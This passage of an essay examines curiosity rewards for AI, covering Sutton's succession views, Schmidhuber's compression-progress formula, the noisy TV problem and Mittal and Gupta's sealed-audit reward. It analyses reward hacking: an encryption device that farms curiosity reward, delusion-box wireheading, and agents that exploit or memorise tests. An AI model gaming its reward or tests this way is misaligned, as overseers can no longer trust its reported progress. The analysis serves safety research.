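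total reward = task reward + β × reward for understanding

The designer picks the number β. If it is zero, the machine is still a reinforcement learner and could still be superintelligent by McCarthy's definition. Sutton's "should" is therefore a recommendation to designers, not a prediction about intelligence. The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with his premise about disunity, because getting all the world's AI developers to set β above zero would take the same control over them that he says nobody has to make them stop.

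The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks it is a mistake to build a machine that optimises hard for any fixed objective. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he compares such an objective to King Midas's wish and imagines an AI that prevents climate change by eliminating the people who cause it. He counts the "souped-up RL system" that Sutton and others imagine among the machines with a fixed objective. Adding a reward for understanding wouldn't remove the danger, because the machine would optimise hard for that reward too.

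Sutton might say that curiosity needs no separate reward. "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper he co-wrote, hypothesised that maximising total reward may be enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities, according to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). If so, a machine might learn to explore because exploring increases its reward, but it would then value exploration only as a means to that reward.

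Sutton's current research relates more closely to curiosity. At MIT he played a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and put its questions into words, such as whether it could get a toy to make the same sound again. He said that this kind of play isn't random and that a general AI would need something like it. In his proposed design, Oak (short for "options and knowledge"), the agent would set problems for itself. When it notices a feature of its world, such as the sound, it poses the sub-problem of making that feature occur. Solving the sub-problem gives the agent an option, a way of behaving that it can reuse. The agent then learns what the option leads to and adds that knowledge to its model of the world.

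An agent like this would spend much of its time on problems nobody had given it, before it knew whether the answers would be useful. It might look very much like a curious child. But The Tech reports that the agent would generate its sub-problems in pursuit of reward, so if a kind of play stopped helping it earn reward, it would tend to learn to do something else. Sutton also can't yet show that the design works at scale, because neural networks still tend to lose old knowledge, or the ability to learn, when they learn continually.

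In the interview with Patel, Sutton describes AIs that explore by sending out copies of themselves. An AI with spare computing power could enlarge its own mind, or it could make a copy to "go learn something interesting on the other side of the planet" and report back. Sutton doesn't know which it should do, but he warns that what the copy brings back might contain viruses or hidden goals. "You can lose your mind this way," he said. A cautious AI might therefore keep its copies at home or refuse to absorb what they had learned.

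Sutton and Javed, his former student and co-founder, start from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents, so no agent can ever finish learning about it. Javed told Sequoia Capital that different minds would learn different things because they would have different experiences. The hypothesis is a good reason to think that superintelligent machines won't run out of things to discover. Whether they would look for things that don't affect their goals still depends on their reward.

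### Patel's objections

Patel accepted all four premises but objected to Sutton's reassurance that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring, as Moravec does. He answered that even the prospect of more capable future humans could be worrying. The Nazis were human, and if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would be "quite concerned about just handing off power to them".

Sutton's own comparison supports this. He suggested that we might be like the Neanderthals, who "give rise to Homo sapiens". In fact the Neanderthals were mostly our cousins. They disappeared within several thousand years of the arrival of modern humans in Europe, even though the two were related, and left a small share of their DNA in people alive today.

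Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over things like who controls the atom bombs. He added that how people feel about change depends on how good they think the present is, and he thinks it is "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that a Russian fed up with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change it would be before supporting it. This seems right, since being unhappy with the present is a reason to look for something better, and a superintelligence with terrible values would be worse.

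Sutton then warned against entitlement, the feeling that because "we are here first" the future should always go our way. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks humans should rule for ever simply because they are human. But Patel's argument didn't rely on humans having been here first, since a visitor from another galaxy with no stake in the matter could also object to a cruel successor. Sutton added that people have little control over the long-term future and would do better to work on their own lives and families than to fight over the universe. This is sensible advice for most people, but by Sutton's own account AI developers choose the reward, which gives them far more influence over a successor's behaviour than anyone else has.

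He also said that change should be voluntary and not "imposed on people", and called this very important. This is his best answer to the fear of a violent takeover, because a voluntary change would rule one out. But it is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. If people are free to refuse succession, it might not happen, and if it will happen whatever they choose, it will be imposed on those who refuse. Sutton could mean that the change will come through many small, voluntary choices. But people can agree to each step without agreeing to the outcome, as with Moravec's household robots.

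Sutton hopes that humans and AIs will live in peace by cooperating. He told the Singapore audience that we should change the world AIs live in instead of changing the AIs, so that cooperation becomes natural to them. According to NUS, he said that people raised where cooperation isn't rational won't cooperate. But by the same logic, an AI would have less reason to cooperate with humans as they had less to offer it, unless it also cared about humans or about cooperation for its own sake. Humans would have less to offer if power flowed to the most intelligent, as he predicts.

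Patel suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children. Parents shouldn't plan their children's careers, but they can try to give them sound values in case they end up in positions of power. "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" Sutton asked. Patel didn't think so, but said that parents still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton's question would be a strong objection to building one complete moral theory into every AI, but Patel hadn't proposed that. It also raises a problem for Sutton's own view, because without agreed values it is unclear what could make one universe "the best" or superintelligence an unalloyed good. Sutton recommends rewarding AIs for understanding their environment without waiting for universal agreement, and developers could try to make AIs honest without waiting for it either.

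## How Schmidhuber builds curiosity into a machine

Sutton told Patel that a machine's reward should include something for increasing understanding, but a program can give that reward only if it can measure understanding. In his work on artificial curiosity, Schmidhuber eventually concluded that a machine has understood something new when it can describe its observations in fewer bits than before, and that its reward should be the number of bits saved.

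Schmidhuber starts with babies in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, his 2010 review of the work. He notes that even a baby that isn't hungry or thirsty moves its eyes, fingers and tongue to find out what happens. It soon tires of effects it already understands and of those it can't make sense of at all. It stays interested in things it doesn't yet understand but could easily learn.

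### The four parts

To get similar behaviour from a machine, Schmidhuber combines four parts:

1. A world model predicts what the agent will observe, given everything it has observed and done so far.
2. A learning rule adjusts the model so that its predictions improve.
3. An intrinsic reward measures how much the model has just improved.
4. A reinforcement learner, which he calls the controller, chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward.

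The controller uses ordinary reinforcement learning, but it is rewarded for improvements in the model instead of wins at chess. A designer who also wants the machine to do a job can add the reward for the job to the reward for improving the model, which is Sutton's formula with β set to 1.

Schmidhuber gives the example of a world full of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new geometric pattern that the model can learn quickly, and each blue box contains white noise, a random signal with no pattern. Opening a red box improves the model and so earns a reward, while opening a blue one earns nothing. The controller therefore learns to open the next unopened red box. It has never seen what is in that box, but earlier red boxes earned rewards, so it has learned to look for something it doesn't yet know.

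### From error to improvement

In the first version, from 1990, the controller earned a reward whenever the model made a mistake, on the idea that mistakes show where there is still something to learn. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) describes this system as a zero-sum game, in which the controller gains exactly what the model loses. The controller looks for situations that the model predicts badly. Once the model learns to predict them, the controller stops earning rewards there and has to find new situations.

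This works only if the model can learn from its mistakes. If the agent finds a die, its model will be wrong about five rolls in six however long it practises, so the controller could earn rewards for ever by rolling the die. The same problem arises with a process that follows strict laws but is too complicated for the model to learn.

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) fixed this by rewarding improvement instead of error. He added a second network that estimates how reliable the model's predictions are in each situation, and made the reward equal to the change in that estimate. With the die, the estimate soon settles at about one correct prediction in six, so rolling it again earns almost no reward. The agent also tends to learn easy subjects first and leave harder ones for later, because its predictions improve fastest on the easy ones.

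### The formula

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber generalizes the idea from prediction to compression. The two are closely related because an agent needs very few bits to record events that its model gave high probabilities. This number of bits is the same measure of surprise that developers use to train language models. The agent needs to store only the model and whatever the model got wrong, so a better model shortens the whole record.

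After each step, the agent works out

reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

where C is the number of bits it takes to describe the history with the help of that model. The count has to include the model itself. Otherwise the agent could adopt a "model" that was just a copy of everything it had seen, which would fit the past perfectly without explaining any of it.

Schmidhuber also insists on testing both models on the same history, including the latest observation. If the agent instead compared its old description of a shorter history with its new description of a longer one, almost every observation would look like a loss, because the longer history takes more to describe.

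Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 bits from each of three sources. The first is a constant signal, which it can already describe in 10 bits ("all zeros, a thousand times"). The second is noise. The third looks like noise at first but follows a rule. Once the agent learns the rule, it needs only 200 bits to describe the rule and the remaining details.

| Source | Bits under old model | Bits under new model | Reward now | Reward afterwards |
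|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant signal | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawful signal | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 0 |

The lawful signal and the noise have the same bit count until the agent learns the rule. An agent rewarded for error, measured in bits, would at first get 1,000 from each. After learning the rule, it would get 200 from the lawful signal and still 1,000 from the noise, so it would turn to the noise just when it had understood the signal.

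The agent might also learn the rule in stages, going from 1,000 bits to 600 and then to 200. It would earn 400 twice, again totaling 800. However many stages there are, the intermediate lengths cancel out, and the total is the first length minus the last. A fixed set of data therefore contains a limited amount of reward, and the agent can eventually earn more only by finding new data, which drives it to explore.

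Data can't be compressed below the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. No program can calculate this length for all data, so an agent that has stopped making progress generally can't tell whether it has found every pattern or missed some.

### What boredom depends on

Schmidhuber's agent gets bored in the sense that it stops choosing actions from which it no longer expects to learn. This can happen in a dark room, where it soon predicts everything perfectly, or in front of a screen of white noise, where its predictions never improve. Standard information theory treats white noise as being as surprising as a signal can be, but Schmidhuber rejects that notion of surprise because there is nothing in the noise to learn.

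Schmidhuber uses the dark room against a rival theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, whose agents act to make their observations more predictable. Friston and colleagues anticipated the objection that such an agent should retire to a dark room and cover its ears. Schmidhuber replies that his own agents would not stay there, because they get no reward once the room is predictable. They leave to find something they can learn, which Moravec's bored robot had no reason to do.

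But boredom depends on the learner as well as on the world. The digits of π look random, and a program that only searches for statistical patterns will never do better than guessing the next one, yet a very short program can calculate them all. An agent with the wrong learning method would therefore treat π as noise. Schmidhuber accepts that his agent will also give up on things that would take too much effort to learn. So a curious machine could be bored even when there are many discoveries to make, if it is bad at making that kind.

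The formula is also hard to apply exactly. An agent that did so would have to store everything it has ever observed. Schmidhuber doesn't think this is absurd, and estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of input at about 100,000 bits per second, comparable to a film of reasonable resolution. But checking each new model against the whole record takes a long time, so the reward for an observation may arrive long after the agent made it, and the controller then has to work out which action earned it. The systems that he and his colleagues built between 1991 and 2002 avoided these problems by using only part of the history, so they only approximate the formula.

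### Early experiments

The 1991 paper includes a test in a small artificial world with 100 states. Some of the world's responses to the agent were random and others were predictable, and the model had to learn the predictable ones. The model's error fell up to ten times faster when curiosity guided the agent than when the agent moved at random. Schmidhuber explains that the curious agent soon found the states where it could still improve and concentrated on them, while the random one kept visiting states where there was nothing to learn.

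In *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (1995), Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured progress by how much each observation changed the agent's estimates of probabilities. Their larger test world had 100 states, with 100 actions in each. In each of the first 99 states, one action moved the agent to the next state and the other 99 did nothing. In the last state, every action sent the agent to a random state, with all 100 equally likely.

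The curious agent learned to head for the last state as quickly as it could. It could never learn where it would land next, but it could learn the odds, and that takes many tries. It was supposed to get bored with noise, and it eventually would have, because its reward for each try shrank roughly in proportion to the number of tries it had already made.

The agent's model was scored on how much of the world's randomness it had captured, and a perfect model would score about 460.5. To reach 459, random exploration needed 1.6 billion trials and the curious agent needed 26 million, about 60 times fewer. The advantage was much smaller early on. To reach 170, random exploration needed 3 million trials and the curious agent needed 1.1 million. In a smaller world with ten states, the curious agent did far worse at first, because it took a while to find where it could learn anything. It pulled ahead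 only after more than 8,000 trials.

These results show that the mechanism works, but not how well it would work in a world like ours. Random exploration is a weak baseline, and Storck and colleagues wrote that they would like to compare their method with better ones. They also put everything worth knowing in one place, which favours an agent that can find it and stay there.

From 1997 Schmidhuber tried a more ambitious design, in which two learners called the left brain and the right brain bet against each other. One proposes an experiment, which is a small program to run, and predicts the result. If the other predicts something different, it can accept the bet, and the loser transfers intrinsic reward to the winner. Each learner therefore does best by finding an experiment whose result it can predict and its opponent can't. As they played, the learners built increasingly complex skills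 in several stages, reusing the simpler ones.

### Why build it in?

In several of these experiments, curious agents also got better at outside tasks because they could use what they had learned while exploring. But exploration doesn't always help. Schmidhuber says more than once that curiosity can "kill the cat", and Storck and colleagues mention one environment in which exploration sped up the agent's other task and another in which it slowed the task down.

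In the 2008 paper he also concedes that a machine with unlimited computing power wouldn't need a built-in drive, because an ideal reinforcement learner would find out for itself whether exploring helped and explore exactly as much as it should. Real machines have limited computing power, and outside rewards may be so rare that a machine would take far too long to learn that curiosity helps. He therefore "prewires" curiosity, on the assumption that a better explanation of the past can only help in predicting the future and solving tasks. He openly sets aside the cases where curiosity does harm.

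The designer adds curiosity because knowledge is useful, but the machine gets its reward for learning whether or not the knowledge proves useful. Evolution may have done something similar with humans. People presumably enjoy finding things out because their ancestors benefited from it, and they still enjoy it when it brings no benefit. Rewarding learning itself is the best mechanism so far for the successionist's second step, that machines will value inquiry for its own sake. However, it works only if somebody chooses to include the reward and the trained machine comes to value the learning it was rewarded for.

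### Science, art and jokes

Schmidhuber thinks his formula for making robots explore also explains why people do science, make art and laugh at jokes.

Science is Schmidhuber's best example. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write down, but it lets people describe the paths of many falling apples in far fewer bits. Einstein's general relativity then accounted for many of the deviations from Newton's predictions, which saved more bits. Schmidhuber would call any unusually large saving like this a discovery.

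His account of music is similar. People want to hear a song that is unfamiliar but has a pattern they can pick up, not one they have just heard ten times in a row or one whose rhythm and harmonies are completely strange to them. He thinks this explains why Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop, and why it tends to appeal more to people who have studied its principles.

Schmidhuber illustrates humour with a joke on his web page about the theory. Biological organisms are driven by the "Four Big F's": feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The reader expects another word beginning with F, so the last word takes extra bits to record. Then the reader sees how it fits, and the extra bits are no longer needed. According to Schmidhuber, the bits saved are the fun. He also noticed an idiotic grin in the mirror whenever he made progress at juggling, and later saw the same grin on his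 small daughter when she first stood up.

These examples are appealing, but it is easy to find a pattern after the fact in things people already enjoy. The AI researcher Moshe Looks (2010) raised two objections. The first, which he credits to someone named Rayhawk, is that some things that are interesting by this definition don't interest humans. For example, someone who noticed that a long list of delivery dates followed a simple rule could save thousands of bits, far more than a joke does, but would probably not find the discovery funny. The second is that people irrationally overvalue rewards that come soon, so they have preferences that compression progress doesn't account for.

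Schmidhuber suggested a way to test the theory. Experimenters could show people sequences with a hidden pattern and ask how much they were enjoying themselves. Their enjoyment should peak when their predictions are improving fastest, and vanish once the predictions are perfect or stop improving. In 2008 he was still proposing such experiments, though he could cite work by Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti. In 2005 they had found that a measure like the one in the 1995 paper was better than earlier approaches at predicting some patterns in where people look.

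AI might carry on human curiosity even if the formula doesn't explain human laughter, because a machine could be curious in Schmidhuber's sense without sharing human tastes. But if the formula leaves out a large part of what interests people, a machine built on it would carry on a narrower kind of curiosity than ours.

### Predicting what will be interesting

Another gap in the formula is that it measures learning only after it has happened, but an agent has to decide beforehand what to study. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) address this problem in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. They define how interesting something is as the compression progress an agent can still expect from it, and ask whether past progress helps predict future progress.

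Suppose an agent is working on a fixed set of data and tries more and more complex models. Most of them don't help, but now and then one makes the whole description much shorter, which is a breakthrough. The authors call the distance since the last breakthrough the stagnation length. It is the number of bits of complexity that the agent has added to its models since then without any further gain. If this number is s, they prove that

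chance of another breakthrough ≈ 2⁻ˢ

apart from a factor that depends on the length of the data. Each further bit without success therefore halves the chance, and ten bits cut it to about a thousandth of what it was. Surprisingly, the size and number of the earlier breakthroughs hardly matter compared with how recent the last one was. Many existing systems look mainly at how large the recent progress was.

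The result depends on what kind of data the agent is likely to meet, so the authors compare three assumptions, or priors, which they explain with a monkey at a keyboard:

- Under the Length Prior, the monkey types the data directly, so all strings of the same length are equally likely.
- Under the Algorithmic Prior, the monkey types a computer program and the data are its output, so data with a short explanation are likelier.
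- Under the Speed Prior, the monkey must first type a time limit, which the program has to meet, so data that take long to compute are unlikely.

The chance of a breakthrough falls exponentially under both the Length Prior and the Algorithmic Prior, but the expected progress is much larger under the second. Suppose the agent's best description so far is 1,000 bits long, and it has tried models of up to 200 bits. Under the Length Prior, the next breakthrough, if one comes, should save only about 2 bits. Under the Algorithmic Prior, it should save about 400, leaving a final description of about 600 bits. Such a breakthrough is also about 800 times more likely under the Algorithmic Prior, so the expected progress is about 160,000 times as large, though it can still be tiny after a long stagnation. Under the Speed Prior, the agent should expect almost no further progress, because it would already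 have found any better description that was quick to compute.

The proofs are seriously limited because most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible. The times are so long because the proofs convert a model's complexity into computing time using the Busy Beaver function, the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

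The paper therefore also reports experiments on three very simple kinds of computer. One rewrites strings of letters, another updates a row of cells by a fixed rule, and the third runs a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. The experiments covered every program up to a certain length, about 2.3 billion in Brainfuck alone, and ran each for up to 100,000 steps. In all three, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress remained on average. The results under the Speed Prior were less pessimistic than in the theory.

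An agent could use this as a rule of thumb and work on whatever has most recently given it an insight. But the theorem covers only further thinking about the same data. Kepler spent years on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars before he found that its orbit was an ellipse, and an agent following the rule might have given up sooner. When astronomers build a better telescope, they get new data, so a long stagnation beforehand is much less useful for predicting what they will find.

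Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that their priors describe the most interesting parts of the world. In subjects such as biology or the weather, each discovery tends to uncover a new layer of puzzles, so they would expect a long record of discoveries to be a sign of more to come, even after a pause. Nobody has yet worked out which formal assumptions would favour data of this kind. They ask how a world must be structured "to enable never-ending progress", and leave the question open. A machine could go on making discoveries for a very long time if its world had endless layers of puzzles, but otherwise it would eventually run out, however curious it was.

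They also leave open how a machine could learn to predict its own progress. One existing approach is to ask a language model what would be worth learning next, since it was trained on a great deal of human writing about what people find interesting. The researchers acknowledge that this works in practice but don't expect it to be enough, because what helps a human learn may not help a machine that learns differently and already knows different things. They think humans and machines might come to share a sense of what is interesting. Until then, a machine that followed its own compression progress might ignore questions that fascinate people and spend its time on patterns no human would notice.

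## How a curiosity reward can be earned without discovery

A designer who rewards a machine for learning wants discoveries, but training only favours whatever raises the calculated reward. Schmidhuber's first curious agents could have earned rewards forever by rolling a die. Researchers now usually call this trap the "noisy TV". A television that shows random pictures will always surprise a viewer who tries to predict the next one, so an agent rewarded for surprise may never stop watching.

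### The noisy TV

Schmidhuber had switched from rewarding prediction error to rewarding improvement in prediction by 1991, but many later researchers went back to error because it is easy to calculate at scale. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested how much an agent could achieve with error as its only reward, in 54 simulated environments that included 48 Atari games and Super Mario Bros. After each action, the agent predicted what it would observe next, usually as a short numerical summary of the screen, and its reward was the size of its error.

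One version of the curious agent outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, although it was never rewarded for points. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could easily predict. Burda and colleagues think the agents did well partly because game designers lead players through new things. In a few games, such as Atlantis, the curious agent did worse than random play.

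The researchers didn't see the noisy TV problem in any of these games, so they built an environment to produce it, a maze of nine rooms where the agent started in the room farthest from the goal. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal didn't find it in any trial. With a curiosity reward added, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

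Suppose the TV has 1,024 equally likely channels. Even an agent that knows this will get 10 bits of surprise each time it changes the channel, because log₂ 1,024 = 10. A new corridor may be more surprising at first, but it stops producing a reward once the agent knows its way around. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning method or a restricted view of the environment can also keep the agent surprised, even if the TV isn't truly random.

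Later methods avoid the trap to varying degrees. An agent can try to predict only the parts of the scene that its own actions affect, which lets it ignore a TV that changes by itself but not one it can operate with a remote control. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), rewarding the agent for visiting states it has rarely seen works reliably in small grid worlds. Larger worlds often have too many states to count. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) describes an agent that learns to make its summaries of neighbouring frames as similar as possible. Random pictures then all get roughly the same summary, so the TV becomes easy to predict. This method might also hide a rapidly changing signal that did have a pattern.

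Rewarding compression progress avoids this trap by design, because an agent can't keep finding shorter descriptions of noise. Mittal and Gupta (2026) prove a version of this in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*. An agent's total improvement on a random source can't exceed the number of bits per observation that its first model needs, minus the number needed by a model that uses the true odds. If the first model needs 13 bits per picture and a perfect one needs 10, the agent can improve by at most 3 bits per picture, however long it watches.

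### A device that hides zeros

Schmidhuber presented his theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI (The New Atlantis, 2009). The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that Schmidhuber also proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal to give an AI, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. During questions, Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would make more compression progress by building a device that encrypts a regular stream of data and later reveals the key.

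Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key. Without the key the result looks like noise, so the agent needs about a million bits to record it. Then the device reveals the key. The agent can now describe the block as a million zeros encrypted with that key, which takes 256 bits for the key and perhaps 5,000 for the decryption program. The device then picks a new key and starts again.

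| Round | Bits before using the key | Bits after using the key | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,256 | 5,256 | 995,000 |
| 2 | 1,005,512 | 5,512 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1,005,768 | 5,768 | 1,000,000 |

From the second round on, the agent has the decryption program, so its reward each round is the full length of the block in bits. After a thousand rounds it has earned about a billion bits of reward but learned only one method of decryption and a thousand random keys.

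Real science probably couldn't earn the agent more reward, because an agent can't save more bits than it has observed. If the agent took in 100,000 bits per second, Schmidhuber's figure for the human senses, the device could complete a round every ten seconds and turn more than 99.9 percent of that input into reward. Anything the agent observed in nature would be partly familiar and partly noise, and neither part would earn a reward.

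Any fixed set of data offers limited reward, which was supposed to drive the agent to explore. The device produces endless new data in one place, so the agent can keep earning reward without exploring.

### What a better compressor would learn

A clever agent could work out how the device operates and still not get bored. After a few rounds it would know that the next block will be encrypted zeros, but without the key it couldn't predict the block's million bits or compress them. Searching for the key would mean trying up to 2²⁵⁶ possibilities (about 10⁷⁷). Trying them all would take a computer more than 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion keys per second.

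A better reply is that Schmidhuber's rule requires the old and new models to describe the same history, which includes the key by the time the agent calculates its reward. If the old model already contains the rule that a key unlocks the block before it, it can also describe the latest block in a few bits, so the agent earns almost nothing. The agent gets the 995,000 bits only once, for learning how the device works, which is a real but dull discovery.

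However, this protects only an agent whose model can process the whole record before describing any of it. Many practical models predict each observation from earlier ones, so they reach the block before the key. The old model predicts the block badly, while a new model that has memorised the key predicts it perfectly, so the agent earns its million bits in every round. The device could also use a different cipher each time, so that even an agent whose model processes the whole record first would always have a little to learn.

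The newest version of the theory doesn't clearly solve the problem. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider objects most interesting when they make possible new descriptions of what the agent has already stored, as a decryption key does. Their rule of thumb, to favour whatever has brought progress most recently, doesn't help either, since an agent that used the device would have made progress within the last few seconds.

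A rule against rewarding the agent for data it produced itself would probably exclude most experiments if it were strict enough to exclude the device, because scientists also produce much of their own data, for example by smashing particles together. People also enjoy having a pattern hidden from them and then revealed, as in a detective novel. There is nothing wrong with that, but someone who did nothing else would not be exploring much.

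The objection is strongest against an AI whose goal is compression progress itself. An agent merely trained with that reward, in places with no such device, might come to value ordinary discovery and ignore the device when it found one. But the formula alone couldn't guarantee that curiosity, which would depend on how the training turned out.

### Short seeds and impatient learners

Rayhawk's objection, that some compression progress would bore humans, rests on a similar trick. Looks's *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* explains it with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short random input, the seed, into a longer sequence that looks random. An n-bit seed can produce a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. The agent has to store the whole sequence until it reads the seed, and after that it needs to store only about n bits. A 20-bit seed therefore saves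 about a million bits, and each extra bit in the seed roughly doubles the saving.

Looks points out that the trick depends on whether computing time is counted. If it isn't, the agent can describe the sequence with a program that tries every seed until one reproduces the first part of it. This description takes about n bits, and learning the actual seed barely shortens it.

Looks also considers a measure that adds one bit for each doubling of the running time. He estimates that learning an n-bit seed would then save only about log₂ n bits, because trying every seed takes roughly n times as long as producing the sequence from the right one. For a 20-bit seed, the saving is about 4 bits.

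Yudkowsky's device would also earn much less reward under this measure. The search would count as about 256 bits for the stored part of the block and 264 for the running time, so revealing the key would save a few hundred bits instead of a million. But no real agent could finish the search, or even check that this description worked. Looks accepts that compression progress is meant for such limited agents.

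He therefore suggests weighting progress by the kind of data, with no weight for pseudorandom sequences and some for books and images of human faces. He calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical. However, the designer has to decide in advance what is worth understanding. In 1960, few designers would have given much weight to a faint, steady hiss in a radio antenna, which turned out to be the afterglow of the Big Bang.

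Looks's other caveat concerns how people value future rewards. A standard reinforcement learner discounts exponentially, so a reward r that is t hours away is worth rγᵗ. Humans and many animals come closer to hyperbolic discounting, where it is worth r/(1 + t). Offered 10 points now or 15 in an hour, a hyperbolic discounter values the options at 10 and 7.5 and takes the 10. Ten hours earlier, it valued them at about 0.9 and 1.25, so it planned to wait. An exponential discounter's preference between the two would not change as they got closer.

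Looks thinks this is why people like experiences that limit how fast they can take them in, even when they could learn more at their own pace. An agent that heavily discounted the future would also have even less reason to spend ten years building a telescope when the encryption device rewarded it every ten seconds.

### Knowledge-seeking agents and the delusion box

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau took a different approach in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. His agent starts with a huge set of hypotheses about what kind of world it is in and gives each a probability. It then acts to rule out as much of that probability as it can. If it had eight equally likely hypotheses, it would choose an experiment that eliminates four of them over an experiment that eliminates one.

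This agent would gain little from the encryption device. In Orseau's theory it has unlimited computing power, so it could work out the key from the encrypted block and would learn nothing from seeing the key afterwards. In each round it would watch a million bits and learn only 256 bits about the device, so almost any other part of the world would be a better use of its time.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked which agents would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything. They compared four agents with the same unlimited intelligence but different goals.

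| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Its reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal seeker | Observations that count as reaching a goal | Fakes those observations |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions | Shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge seeker | Hypotheses ruled out | Avoids using it constantly |

The reinforcement learner doesn't even need to be certain that the box exists. Rewards in this model run from 0 to 1, and the agent will use the box at the latest when

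probability that the box exists > 1 / (2 − r)

where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If it expects 0.5, it will start once it is about 67 percent sure.

The knowledge seeker behaves differently because it can't learn what is on the other side of the box from pictures it programmed itself, and those pictures block its view of the evidence it could learn from. Ring and Orseau argue for this but don't prove it rigorously. Their argument strictly covers only an idealised agent that can already foresee the results of its actions, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They didn't consider an agent that seeks compression progress, but such an agent might program the box to be roughly an encryption device.

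*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes another remedy for self-deception, which is to define the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that wants a real diamond then gains nothing by faking a picture of one. This helps less with curiosity, which rewards the agent for improving the model itself.

Orseau's original agent resisted the delusion box but could still get stuck on a noisy TV. It was designed for worlds without randomness, and in a random one it could mistake noise for information. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

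In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed this with an agent that seeks information about which world it is in and doesn't count noise as information. If it is already sure that a coin is fair, another toss teaches it nothing, even though it can't predict the result. They show that the agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. But in its most general form, the agent considers every computable world, which no real computer could do, and they tested the idea only in toy experiments.

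### A test the agent can't touch

Mittal and Gupta's method needs no unlimited computing power. They score the agent's model on a sealed audit, a fixed test that the agent can't choose, change or look at. After each round of learning,

reward = old error on the test − new error on the test

The reward is negative if the model gets worse. As with compression progress on fixed data, the steps in between cancel out, so the total reward equals the overall improvement on the test. The agent gets no reward for learning the encryption device's keys, because they don't help it with the test.

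A real test has only a limited number of questions, so a model's score may be a little off. Mittal and Gupta prove that if the score of every model the agent could reach is off by at most Δ, the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ. This limit stays the same however many steps the agent takes, because only the errors in the first and last scores matter.

They also show how easily designers can lose this guarantee:

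- If the designer ignores negative rewards, an agent can forget something and earn a reward for relearning it. In their experiment, such an agent collected 1.42 points while its model got slightly worse.
- If the agent's score comes from data it chose itself, it can pick data that flatters it. The apparent progress was about 40 times the progress on the sealed test.
- If the agent can train on the test, it can memorise the answers. With 24 test items, its score improved by 2.39 points while its performance on new items fell by 1.50.
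- Even if the agent sees only its score, it can gradually learn to exploit the test by trying many small changes. This worked in all 20 runs with a test of 200 items and 8,000 attempts. Rounding the scores or drawing fresh items prevented it.

Schmidhuber's formula tests the agent on its own history, which the agent helps to choose. The formula therefore lacks the guarantee, which is why the encryption device works.

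Mittal and Gupta also compared different rewards on a set of grid puzzles, testing each reward in 20 runs. The agent could train on 24 learnable kinds of puzzle and 8 that were pure noise.

| What guided the choice of puzzles | Training spent on noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the sealed test | 21.9% | 38.7% |
| Prediction error | 50.4% | 33.8% |
| Prediction error on what the agent can affect | 17.9% | 34.7% |
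| Random choice | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| Knowing which puzzles are noise | 0% | 39.1% |

Rewarding prediction error clearly worked badly, as the noisy TV problem would suggest. The sealed-test reward did only slightly better than random choice, both in avoiding noise and in accuracy. The theorem shows that this reward is hard to fake, but it doesn't show that an agent will learn much faster with it.

The seal causes further problems if the machine outlives or replaces humanity. The total reward can't exceed the amount by which the model can still improve on the test, so a fixed test eventually stops rewarding the agent for learning. It might not reward discoveries in another galaxy unless they helped answer questions that someone wrote on Earth. Somebody would have to keep adding questions and hiding them from a machine that might be far more intelligent than they were. If the machine took over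 that job, the test would no longer be sealed.

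## Whether a very intelligent machine needs to be curious

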